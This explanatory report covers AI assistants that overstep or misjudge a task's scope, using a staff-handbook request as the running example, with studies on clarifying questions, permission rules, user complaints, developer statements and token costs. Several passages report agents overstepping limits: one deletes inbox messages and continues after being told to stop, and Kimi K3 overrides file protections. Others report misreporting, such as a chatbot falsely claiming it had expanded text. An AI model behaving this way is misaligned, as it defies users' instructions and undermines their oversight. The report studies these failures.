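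Three people also compared 30 outlines based on the trained model's questions with outlines from OpenAI's o3-mini. They preferred the trained model's in 50% of cases and o3-mini's in 22%. This is encouraging for drafting, but the sample is small. The model was also rewarded for uncovering hidden requirements in up to five questions, with no penalty for asking, so it didn't learn when to stop.

The simulated user may also have been more helpful than a real user would be. For the mathematics lessons, the trained model asked how it could "create a flexible lesson-plan framework" that adapts to the pupils' engagement. A simulated user with a hidden procedure can look up an answer, but a teacher might reasonably reply that they had wanted the assistant to work that out.

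*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to ask clarifying questions for image generation and tested the approach with real people. Training rewarded the model for using questions to recover details removed from descriptions of photographs. When the model could ask one question per missing detail, training raised the share it recovered from 27.7% to 78.2%. Training made no real difference when the model could not ask questions, so the improvement came from better questions rather than better guesses.

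In the follow-up study, 76 people tried to reproduce a photograph with the original or the trained model. The trained model helped them get closer to the photograph with fewer questions and in less time. However, these people could see the result they were aiming for, whereas the handbook's owner may still be deciding what the handbook should say.

In the simulations, the trained model was worse at judging when it had asked enough. When it could choose when to stop, it usually stopped too early and recovered less. Its questions were also at least 20 words longer than before, so the number of questions doesn't fully measure the effort they require from the user.

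### Asking too much

Models can also interrupt users without good reason. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed details from agent tasks to create 285 underspecified versions and let the agents ask a simulated user questions. An LLM judge then checked the questions for faults. Among the trials in which each model asked anything, the judge found over-asking in 38% for GPT-5.2, 22% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 15% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 8% for Gemini 3 Flash.

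The extra questions didn't always help. The table shows results from two of the three benchmarks. A task again counts as solved if any of three attempts worked.

| Benchmark and model | Trials with a question | Solved without asking | Solved when able to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42% | 74% |
| Tool use, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39% | 71% |
| Coding, GPT-5.2 | 81% | 69% | 91% |
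| Coding, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 79% | 79% |

On the tool-use tasks, GPT-5.2 and Sonnet both gained 32 points, although GPT-5.2 asked questions in more trials and asked more of them per trial. On the coding tasks, GPT-5.2 gained 22 points, while Sonnet rarely asked and gained nothing. Asking often can therefore be wasteful in one kind of work but useful in another.

Telling a model how much the user minds being interrupted can change how many questions it asks. Across 300 tool-use trials, Sonnet asked 186 questions with its ordinary instructions. It asked 266 when told that the user was waiting to answer, and 124 when told that the user was very busy and should be interrupted only to prevent a factual failure. Being able to ask raised its partial-progress score by 23.3 points with the ordinary instructions, 25.6 with the waiting user and 16.7 with the busy one.

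Asking the waiting user 80 extra questions thus added only 2.3 points, while leaving out 62 questions for the busy user took away 6.6. Past a certain point, Sonnet was mostly asking about things that hardly affected the result. The owner of the handbook could write, "Ask me up to three questions before you start, and only if the answers would change the outline." Nobody has tested that wording, but it limits the number of questions and gives the model a reason to choose them carefully.

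### Questions that users can answer

An assistant should also ask questions that the user can answer. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) removed information from bug reports, had models ask a simulated user about the gaps, and passed the answers to a coding agent. They counted a question as answerable if the original report contained the answer.

The answerable questions tended to ask for something specific that the user could see or share, such as an error message or a version number. Unanswerable ones often asked how the program worked internally or for an opinion about the best design. For the handbook, "Who approves leave?" is easy to answer, but "What is your philosophy of employee wellbeing?" is much harder, and the answer might not change any of the rules.

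Asking more questions didn't reliably lead to more successful repairs. The researchers trained a small model to ask questions that were answerable, specific to the fault and likely to matter for the repair, and compared it with GPT-5 on 250 reports.

| Who asked | Questions per report | Answerable questions | Faults repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | – | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 37% | 35.6% |
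| Trained model | 3.0 | 37% | 36.8% |
| Nobody, but with the full report | 0 | – | 41.6% |

The small model matched GPT-5 while asking 41% fewer questions. About the same share of its questions were answerable, so it must have received fewer answers, roughly 1.1 per report compared with 1.9 for GPT-5. It probably matched GPT-5 because the answers it received were more useful. More than a quarter of its questions were about the error itself, compared with a tenth of GPT-5's, and information about the error was the most strongly associated with a successful repair.

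When the researchers left answerability out of the training, the repair rate fell to 24.4%, barely higher than with no questions. They suspect unanswerable questions clutter the agent's context as well as wasting the user's time. In all these tests, though, "answerable" means the full report contained the answer. A real user might know more than they wrote in the report, or have forgotten some of it.

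The most useful questions for a handbook are probably about facts that affect several parts and that the owner knows offhand, such as who works nights. Those facts vary by document, so the ranking of information from software faults doesn't carry over.

### Approving a plan first

An outline can reveal guesses that the model would never have asked about, such as "Hours: 9 to 5, Monday to Friday". Reading an outline takes longer than answering one question, but one outline may replace several questions.

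Some products include a step like this. Google's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes a report, launched in December 2024 with a research plan that the user could revise or approve before the search began. OpenAI's tool of the same name, which followed in February 2025, asked clarifying questions before researching. Anthropic's Claude Code has a plan mode, in which the agent reads files and proposes changes but waits for approval before editing anything.

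Coding tools also have permission rules for individual actions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes how Claude Code lets users allow or deny particular commands, tools and file locations, or require the agent to ask first. The application enforces these rules. OpenAI's Codex combines approval settings and fixed policies with a sandbox, which limits what the agent can do on the computer.

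Enforcing a rule in software is more reliable than requesting it in the conversation. Yan mentions a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting", but the agent started deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox and carried on when told to stop.

However, permission rules of this kind offer little protection against surplus text. A chat model can add a glossary to its reply without running a command or editing a file, so the software has no separate action to block. If the handbook is in a file, a rule can make the agent ask before editing it, but the owner still has to notice that the proposed edit contains more than they requested.

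### Whether approval catches unrequested work

Yan tested how well people notice when an assistant does more than it was asked to do. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and other errands. Eleven of its 18 actions were necessary for the assigned tasks, and the other seven went beyond them. The extra actions included buying travel insurance for $12, reading private messages and posting publicly that the user was away.

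One group had to approve or deny every action. For the second group, a model allowed eight actions and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven unrequested ones. The third group wrote rules in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. Each rule could allow such actions, forbid them or require the assistant to ask first.

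| Who decided | Unrequested actions blocked | Unrequested actions approved when the assistant asked |
|---|---|---|
| The participant, for every action | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| A model first, then the participant | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| The participant's own rules, then the participant | 39.6% | 66.8% |

Writing rules in advance protected participants less than approving each action did. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the assistant was about to act. They then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went through in this group, participants approved 133 and the other 15 went through automatically.

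The third group may have approved so much because participants assumed that their rules had already dealt with anything serious, but Yan didn't test this. The comparison is also slightly uneven because this group saw only the actions that their rules hadn't settled, and Yan added participants to it after the random assignment. The difference in blocking between this group and the one that approved every action remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, but the difference from the group with the screening model didn't.

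Some of the approvals may have been sensible. Between 84% and 100% of the participants who were asked let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Excluding that action, the approval rate for unrequested actions in the group that decided on everything falls from 40% to 32%. Participants may also have been less careful than they would be at home, because no real money or private messages were at stake.

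Yan's participants judged one action at a time, and nobody has run the same test with outlines. An unrequested section may be even easier to approve than an unrequested purchase, because a heading such as "Glossary" looks harmless and adds no work until someone has to read and maintain the text under it. The owner should therefore compare the outline with the original request and delete anything that wasn't requested, unless the firm would have wanted it anyway.

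## What users and developers report from actual use

Unlike Yan's participants, people who delegate real work to agents have something at stake, and they describe similar problems on public forums. Developers also describe such problems in reports on their own models. These accounts can reveal faults that researchers hadn't thought to test.

### Complaints about agents on Reddit

In a study released in October 2026, Mittal and colleagues collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit forums about AI, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They used GPT-5.1 to find posts in which users described an agent handling a delegated task in a way they hadn't wanted. It flagged 4,367 posts, which contained 6,623 failures. The table lists the kinds of failure closest to the handbook case, with an invented example of each.

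| Failure | What it might look like for the handbook | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring an explicit instruction | Writing the parts after the owner said to wait | 863 | 13.0% |
| Departing from the expected procedure or plan | Merging two parts of an approved outline | 763 | 11.5% |
| Acting on work outside the task | Rewriting the firm's contracts as well | 498 | 7.5% |
| Stopping before the work is done | Sending four of the six parts | 301 | 4.5% |
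| Acting without needed confirmation | Emailing an unapproved draft to all staff | 276 | 4.2% |
| Planning unnecessary or unexpected work | Proposing a separate manual for managers | 117 | 1.8% |
| Asking needlessly | Checking with the owner after every paragraph | 81 | 1.2% |
| Acting outside the assigned role | Rewriting a part when asked for comments | 52 | 0.8% |

Reports of agents ignoring explicit instructions were more common than reports of agents widening the task. The first category covers rules about how to do the work, such as "ask before editing" or instructions to stop.

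One complaint closely resembles the handbook case. As the researchers paraphrase it, the user wanted the agent to give recommendations and leave the deliverable alone, but the agent started rewriting sections of the content. This is one of the 52 failures in the last row, which also covers agents that make changes while in a planning mode.

The researchers used GPT-5.1 to turn samples of the complaints into short first-person scenarios for a survey. In one, a user asks for a small script to be reorganised, and a sub-agent writes a long, formal design document that covers several things the user never mentioned. In another, the user tells the agent to work in only one folder. The agent edits a file in a different project, then does so again a few minutes after a reminder. Details were changed, so the scenarios aren't exact records of incidents, but they reflect what people complained about.

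The researchers had no separate category for excess length. They counted complaints about an agent's conduct but not general dissatisfaction with its output, so a complaint that the section about leave was padded probably wouldn't appear in these figures.

### What the counts can't show

The flagged posts make up 2.7% of the total, but this isn't a failure rate, because people also use these forums for tutorials, product news and general opinion. GPT-5.1 also missed some complaints. On 95 posts that two of the researchers labelled by hand, it found only 66% of the failures, though 95% of the failures it flagged were correct, on average across the categories.

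People also choose what to post about, so how often a failure is reported may not reflect how often it happens. The study found 276 cases of agents acting without needed confirmation and 81 of agents asking needlessly. But participants in the follow-up survey rated needless questions among the least serious failures, at 1.9 on a scale from 1 to 5, so many users may not bother to post about them.

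Coding also dominates the data. The researchers looked for forums about writing, research and administrative work, but those they found had fewer than 100 members and were largely inactive. Someone who asked for an outline of a staff handbook and received six parts of the handbook itself would be unlikely to appear in this dataset.

For these reasons, Mittal and colleagues don't treat the counts as estimates of how common each failure is. They used the posts to find as many kinds of failure as possible.

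Trends over time are also hard to interpret. Failures to follow instructions, plans and expected procedures fell from 31% of the monthly total to 21% over the period, and the researchers suggest that models may have become better at following instructions. But complaints about agents that wasted resources or didn't stop when they should have took up a growing share. The shares must add up to 100%, so part of the fall may only reflect that growth.

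### A survey of experienced users

To estimate how common the failures are, the researchers surveyed 73 frequent users of agents in July and August 2026. Each participant read scenarios for five of the 23 kinds of failure and reported whether they had experienced them. They also rated how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice.

When asked at the start to recall an agent failure they had experienced, only 36 of the 73 participants described a specific one. The scenarios helped them remember, and in 187 of the 365 ratings the participant had experienced the failure. For example, 13 of 16 participants had used an agent that flattered them or apologised too much, although nobody had mentioned this unprompted. How often a failure appeared on Reddit was almost unrelated to how many participants had experienced it (rank correlation 0.03).

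The estimates are rough because only 14 to 17 people rated each kind of failure. Eleven of 17 had seen an agent keep running without making progress, so the true share among such users could be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. The participants also weren't typical users, since 45% worked in software engineering and 32% in research. But 71% used agents for writing and editing, so their experience isn't limited to code.

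Participants tended to rate failures as more serious if they expected them to be harder to notice (the correlation across the 23 kinds was −0.61). They counted acting without needed confirmation among the failures that were both serious and hard to catch. This makes it harder to estimate how common failures are, because people can report only what they notice. Someone who asked for an outline would notice getting six finished parts instead, but the handbook's owner could easily miss one unrequested sentence that promises staff an extra day's leave.

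People who had experienced a failure rated it 0.6 points less serious than those who only thought it plausible. Failures with low ratings could still result in wasted work. Two participants rated failures "slightly serious" and "not at all serious", but both had discarded an agent's work, and one had redone it by hand. The other now tells agents "not to code until we agree on scope" and requires approval before they expand a task. This is similar to asking for an outline before a document is written, but the survey didn't test whether it worked.

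Participants who had experienced a failure most often proposed changing the instructions, which made up 36% of their suggested remedies. When the agent had exceeded its authority, they tended to suggest restricting its permissions instead.

### Two forum posts about documents

Two undated posts on OpenAI's community forum concern documents. Each is one user's report, without the full conversation. In both, the main problem was that the assistant delivered too little.

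*When “Generate the Final Deliverable” Produces Placeholder Output Instead* is the account of a user who uploaded an existing proposal and a logo and asked for a 15-page version to send to a client. The assistant repeatedly returned outlines, placeholder PDFs and barely formatted text, and called them final. It also spent several replies explaining what it lacked, such as photographs and brand guidelines, so the user got too much text in the conversation and too little in the document. The user says they would have accepted clearly marked placeholders in an otherwise complete proposal, but objected to drafts presented as finished work.

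In *No prompts are being followed*, a user reports that ChatGPT outlined a blog post in nine points but covered only six of them when asked to write the post. Twice it apologised and returned six sections again. The paid version wrote about 1,000 words when the user wanted 2,500. When asked to expand the text, it replied that it already had, although nothing had changed.

Staging didn't guarantee a complete document here. In the post, the user gives the length first as up to 2,500 characters and later as 2,500 words. If the prompt set the limit in characters, ChatGPT had only about 400 words for nine sections, which might explain why it dropped some. Its false claim to have expanded the text is harder to excuse. Agents similarly misreported what they had done in 679 of the 6,623 failures in the Reddit complaints.

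### What developers say about their own models

Developers can study conversations that outside researchers never see. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, run monitors over large amounts of internal use to detect unwanted behaviour. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* quotes what three companies have published about recent models:

- Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind Kimi K3, reports "excessive proactiveness". The model sometimes makes unexpected decisions when it runs into a minor problem or the user's intent is ambiguous.
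- Anthropic reports rare attempts by Claude Mythos 5 to get around restrictions in order to achieve some version of the user's goal.
- OpenAI reports cases in which GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded the user's authorisation to keep a task running.

In all three descriptions, the model pursues something the user asked for but takes more freedom than the user gave it. Companies have little reason to invent faults in their own products, so the statements are good evidence that the behaviour occurs, though much weaker evidence of how often, since "rare" and "sometimes" aren't rates. The statements also concern agents taking actions, so they don't show that the same models pad their documents.

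Moonshot suspects that Kimi K3's behaviour comes from training on long tasks. This is plausible, because if nobody is available to answer questions during such training, a model that stops at every small doubt will finish fewer tasks and get less reward. Scoring single replies would have a similar effect, since it gives a model little credit for waiting. But this is speculation, and testing it would require comparing versions of the model trained with and without long tasks.

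Outside tests support the description of Kimi K3, but not the suggested cause. The model edited files when the user had only asked questions. It also overrode file protections in 13 of 100 sessions despite an explicit rule against doing so, while the two other models never overrode them under the same rule.

### OpenAI's revised Model Spec

Developers also publish descriptions of how they want their models to behave. The version of the Model Spec that OpenAI released on 29 October 2026 is organised around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. Mowshowitz (2026) compared it with the previous version in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the two similar in practice.

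By that account, OpenAI wants its models to follow both the letter and the spirit of an instruction. The models should ask for clarification when they need it and check with the user about new opportunities the user might want to pursue, such as adding the missing harassment procedure to the handbook.

OpenAI also says a model shouldn't treat its prediction of what a user might eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. Its example is someone who might regret sending an angry email, but the principle also applies to staged drafting. Even if the model correctly predicts that the owner will approve the outline, it should wait for the approval.

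Mowshowitz reports another piece of advice, that when a question is ambiguous, the model should cover all the possibilities if it can. This could make replies longer. If the owner asks the model to "cover leave", it could write both a short summary and a detailed policy.

OpenAI removed much of the detailed style guidance from the new version of its Model Spec, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A German news article, KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), adds that style should now depend more on users' preferences. The model can infer these from memories and earlier conversations, but Mowshowitz notes that such context shouldn't override the details of a request. If the owner's previous documents all had a FAQ, the model might reasonably suggest one for the handbook, but the length of those documents wouldn't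 justify exceeding the 300-word limit.

Much of the responsibility for length stays with the user, who has to state a preference or rely on the model to infer one. Application developers can also restrict what their users may ask for, within OpenAI's limits.

All of this is evidence only of how OpenAI intends its models to behave. KIberblick quotes the company's admission that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". OpenAI has published tests of how well its models follow the spec, but these cover only text conversations, and the company describes the results as a low-resolution view. It measures agents' behaviour separately, in internal tests.

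### Settings for length

Since GPT-5, OpenAI has given developers a separate control over length, a verbosity setting of low, medium or high. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*, the setting defines a general range of tokens, and prompts can still make a reply longer or shorter within that range. In code, low verbosity gives shorter programs with few comments, while medium and high add structure and explanations.

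The default verbosity setting is medium, so a developer who wants short replies has to change it. The effect of each setting also varies between models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* says that low verbosity shortens GPT-5.5's replies more than it did GPT-5.4's. It also advises developers to specify word budgets and numbers of sections where these matter.

The verbosity setting affects how much a model writes but doesn't specify which parts to write. At low verbosity, the model might write the handbook's six parts in 1,800 words instead of 4,000 and still deliver all six before the owner has approved the outline.

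Developers' claims about how much their models write by default are worth checking. In a December guide, OpenAI (2025) described GPT-5.2 as generally less verbose than its predecessors. On YapBench, GPT-5.2 wrote slightly less surplus text than GPT-5 overall, but much more on questions about a single fact. OpenAI's description was right on average but would have misled someone who mainly asked such questions.

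### Prompting guides

OpenAI describes GPT-5.5 as concise and says it interprets prompts literally and thoroughly. Developers still have to define what counts as success and when the model should stop. For editing, OpenAI offers an instruction to preserve the requested length and structure and not to add "new claims, extra sections, or a more promotional tone" unless asked. The handbook's owner could use this instruction almost unchanged when revising the part on leave.

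OpenAI also recommends reserving words like "always" and "never" for rules with no exceptions. "Never write a part before I approve the outline" would qualify, but "never use a list" probably wouldn't.

Another sample instruction in the same guide tells the model to make reasonable assumptions if the request is clear enough to attempt, and to ask only if the missing information would materially change the answer or create a meaningful risk. This is close to the rule that a question is worth asking when a wrong guess would do more harm than the interruption. However, a model can nearly always attempt a handbook, so an owner who wants it to ask about working hours first should say so.

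OpenAI says GPT-5.6 is better at working out the user's goal and "intended level of work" from context, so users often don't need to prescribe every step. It still advises them to state hard constraints, the points that require their approval, and which ambiguities the model should ask about. Otherwise, a model that is good at inferring the final goal might write a whole handbook when asked only for its outline. OpenAI has since published *Using GPT-6* for its newer models, so advice written for GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 may need retesting.

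Anthropic also publishes separate guides for different models. Its index of these guides lists response length, the length of written documents and task scope among the ways Claude Opus 5 differs from earlier Opus models. The need for advice on length fits the MA-Bench results, where Opus 5 usually exceeded the word limit. The list of differences between Opus 5 and the newer Opus 5.5 doesn't include length or scope, so the older advice on both probably still applies.

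Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* emphasises independent work. It describes the model as particularly effective at complete jobs that take a person hours, days or weeks, and says that the most successful teams give it their hardest unsolved problems. A user who wants one outline and then a pause is using the model quite differently, and may need to make the stopping point especially clear.

When a model works independently, the user also has more to clarify. Anthropic's field guide to Fable 5 says it is the first model with which the quality of the work depends mainly on how well the guide's author can clarify the points left undecided. Planning doesn't always settle these points, because some emerge only once the work is well under way. The handbook's owner might approve a sensible outline and find out only in part four that nobody has decided whether night staff get paid breaks.

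## What the extra text costs

The handbook's owner pays for both the tokens in the surplus text and the working time spent reading it. For a single handbook, the tokens cost a few cents, while the reading can cost several dollars.

### How providers charge

Developers who build on a model pay separately for input tokens (everything the model reads) and output tokens (everything it writes). OpenAI gives the formula in its price list for business customers:

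cost = input tokens × input price + cached input tokens × cached price + output tokens × output price

Output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens on many current models. GPT-6 Astra costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, according to OpenAI. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon both cost $4 and $20. GPT-5.2's output, however, costs eight times as much as its input.

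The main technical reason for the price gap between input and output tokens is that a model can process the tokens of a prompt in parallel but has to write its reply one token at a time. Companies also set prices for commercial reasons, so the ratio between the two prices is only a rough guide to the computing involved.

Providers usually bill reasoning as output too. Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* lists one price for "response and reasoning", so a 200-token outline can cost far more than the price of 200 tokens. OpenAI's price per token stays the same at higher reasoning effort, but the number of tokens the model uses can change.

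Someone with a monthly subscription doesn't normally pay for each reply. But OpenAI's plans have five-hour and weekly usage limits for some products, so extra text may use up the allowance sooner.

### Paying again for earlier turns

The software resends the conversation with every new message, and the provider charges for all of it as input each time. An unrequested glossary in the first turn therefore adds to the cost of every later turn.

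*Caching* reduces this charge. The provider stores its processed version of the start of a prompt and reuses it if the next request begins with exactly the same text. This works well in conversations, because each request repeats the previous one and adds to the end.

Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists the price of storing text for five minutes as 1.25 times the ordinary input price. Reading the stored text back costs 10% of the input price on most Claude models, 5% on Opus 5.5 and 2.5% on Claude Fable 5.2. In an early example from Anthropic, caching cut the cost of a ten-turn conversation with a long system prompt by 53%.

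The saving depends on how quickly the user replies. The five-minute limit includes the time the model spends writing, because it runs from the start of a request, and each reuse restarts it. Willison (2024), in *14th August 2024*, warned that applications sending prompts less often than every five minutes would lose money on caching. An owner who checks each part carefully could easily take longer than five minutes. Anthropic also offers one-hour storage at twice the input price, and AWS's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a 30-minute option for OpenAI's model.

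### YapTax

Borisov and colleagues turned the surplus text in their benchmark of simple prompts into a cost, which they call YapTax:

YapTax = excess output tokens × price per output token

The excess is the number of tokens beyond the minimal sufficient answer, excluding reasoning that the provider reports separately. The table shows each model's overall excess length and its average YapTax per 1,000 prompts, at prices from 31 December 2025, for six of the ten most expensive entries.

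| Model | Excess characters | YapTax per 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 540 | $2.71 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 253 | $2.66 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 285 | $1.65 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 97 | $1.52 |
| GPT-4 | 51 | $1.39 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 226 | $1.20 |

Price can matter as much as length. GPT-4 was the third briefest of the 76 entries but one of the ten costliest, while GLM-4.5, the wordiest, was not. The length score and YapTax aren't directly comparable, because the length score uses medians and YapTax uses an average.

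The formula gives a larger figure per reply for the handbook. The owner asked for an outline of about 200 tokens and received about 5,300. The extra 5,100 tokens cost 10.2 cents at Opus 5.5's price. YapTax does not include the cost of sending those tokens back to the model at later turns.

### One long draft or several short replies

To compare the cost of a staged job, which involves more requests, with that of a single draft, let one unit be the price of an input token. An output token then costs five units. Suppose the owner's prompt is 1,000 tokens, the outline is 200 and each of the six parts is 400. Anthropic estimates that a token is about three-quarters of an English word, so 400 tokens matches the limit of 300 words per part. The owner's approvals are short enough to ignore.

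| Way of getting the handbook | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost in units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reply that keeps to the limits | 1,000 | 2,400 | 13,000 |
| Outline, then all six parts in one reply | 2,200 | 2,600 | 15,200 |
| Outline, then each part in a new chat with only the prompt and the outline | 8,200 | 2,600 | 21,200 |
| Outline, then each part in the same conversation | 14,200 | 2,600 | 27,200 |
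| Unrequested 4,000-word draft | 1,000 | 5,300 | 27,500 |

In the staged conversation, the seven requests contain 1,000, 1,200, 1,600, 2,000, 2,400, 2,800 and 3,200 input tokens. With this repeated text, the job costs about twice as much as a good single reply and slightly less than one overlong draft. Most of the increase comes from requesting the parts separately. Approving the outline and then asking for all six parts together adds only 17% to the cost of a single reply.

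Caching on Opus 5.5 reduces the cost of the staged conversation from 27,200 units to 17,550. The software stores 3,200 tokens at 1.25 units each and reads back 11,000 at 0.05, so input costs 4,550 units instead of 14,200. If the owner takes more than five minutes over every step, the software stores the whole conversation again each time and the total rises to 30,750. One-hour storage would reduce that to 19,950. Caching requires a minimum length of 512 tokens on Opus 5.5 but 4,096 on Claude Haiku 4.5, so a staged handbook of this size wouldn't qualify on Haiku.

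At list prices in late 2026, these are the costs in US cents:

| Way of getting the handbook | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good single reply | 10.4 | 5.2 | 13.0 | 0.13 |
| Staged conversation, with caching | 13.8 | 7.0 | 18.1 | 0.18 |
| Staged conversation, no caching | 21.8 | 10.9 | 27.2 | 0.27 |
| Unrequested draft | 22.0 | 11.0 | 27.5 | 0.28 |

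The figures with caching apply only if the model reads all repeated text from the cache. The choice of model affects the cost far more than the choice of method, since even the unrequested draft costs less than a third of a cent on Luna.

The near tie between staging and the overlong draft also depends on the number of parts, because without caching the repeated input grows roughly with the square of that number. A twelve-part handbook would cost 66,800 units in stages, compared with 54,000 for an unrequested draft twice as long as the original one. Caching on Opus 5.5 would cut the staged cost to about 33,800.

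Reasoning could also make staging more expensive than a single draft, even with caching. This would happen if the model wrote 500 reasoning tokens before every reply, which would add at least 17,500 units to the cost of the staged job but only 2,500 to the cost of the single draft.

However, the owner may reject an overlong draft and then go through all the stages in the same conversation. Without caching, the model then reads the 5,300 rejected tokens seven more times, and the total reaches 91,800 units. Starting again in a new chat reduces the total to 54,700 units.

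### The reader's time

Suppose the owner reads 240 words a minute and values their time at $30 an hour. Reading the 4,000-word draft takes nearly 17 minutes, while the 1,800 words they wanted would take seven and a half. The extra nine minutes are worth about $4.60. Generating the extra 2,900 tokens on Opus 5.5 costs 5.8 cents, so reading the extra text costs about 80 times as much as generating it.

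The result hardly depends on these assumptions. Reading a surplus word costs more than generating it whenever an hour of the reader's time is worth more than

price per output token × tokens per word × words read per hour

An hour's worth of reading costs about 38 cents to generate with Opus 5.5 ($0.00002 per token × 1.33 tokens per word × 14,400 words per hour) and 96 cents with GPT-6 Astra. For someone who reads twice as fast, both figures would double but still be far below any ordinary wage.

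Even if the owner skips the glossary and the FAQ, deciding what to skip could easily take more than seven seconds, which at $30 an hour is worth as much as all the surplus tokens. Skipping is also risky if the surplus text contains a promise to staff that the owner would have deleted.

Staging takes time too. If each extra message takes the owner half a minute, approving an outline and then requesting the six parts one at a time takes about three and a half minutes longer than reading a good single reply, including the time to read the outline. Requesting all six parts together after approving the outline takes only about one minute longer. If a wrong plan would mean reading another 1,800 words, this shorter method saves time on average when the chance of a wrong plan is above 15%. For going part by part to save time, the chance would have to be nearly 50%, unless the owner also expects to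 correct things that an outline can't show, such as the tone.

The token bill can matter more than reading time when nobody reads the text, as when one agent writes drafts for another, or when a company pays for the tokens but its customers do the reading. At the 2025 prices, a service that answered a million simple prompts a month with Gemini 2.5 Pro would have paid about $2,700 a month for the surplus text. If customers had spent two extra seconds on each answer, they would together have lost more than 550 hours a month.

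### Energy

Energy use also rises roughly in proportion to the number of tokens generated. Borisov and colleagues cite measurements by Samsi and colleagues (2023) on the order of joules per token. At one joule each, the 5,100 tokens beyond the outline would use about as much electricity as a 10-watt LED bulb in eight and a half minutes. The measurements are several years old, and current models and chips may use more or less. The amount is tiny for one handbook but adds up over millions of replies.

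### Whether falling prices make surplus text harmless

Surplus text may soon cost almost nothing. If the price of a given level of performance fell tenfold in a year, for example, the cost of the surplus in the handbook draft would fall from 5.8 cents to about 0.6 cents.

The objection is largely right about the token bill, though users may not see the full saving. Someone who keeps moving to the newest model may save much less than someone who buys the same performance at a lower price. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the model's price as 20% below its predecessor's. Prices can also rise. The price of Gemini 4 Carbon doubled on 1 December 2026, when a promotion ended, and Google will double the price of Gemini 3.8 Flash on 1 January 2027. The bill also depends on the number of tokens per task, and OpenAI says it trained GPT-6 Astra to finish tasks with fewer of them.

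Reading time doesn't fall with the price of tokens. If tokens became ten times cheaper, the owner would still spend nine minutes on the surplus, and reading it would then cost about 800 times as much as generating it. Cheaper tokens also remove one reason to keep replies short, so they could leave people with even more surplus text to read.

Even if a cheap model shortened the draft first, the owner would still have to read the long version and compare the two to be sure that nothing important was missing. GPT-6 Luna could read the 5,300 tokens and write a 2,400-token version for less than a fifth of a cent, but the shorter version might leave out the notice period. Chen and colleagues found that agents often damaged earlier content when they revised long reports.
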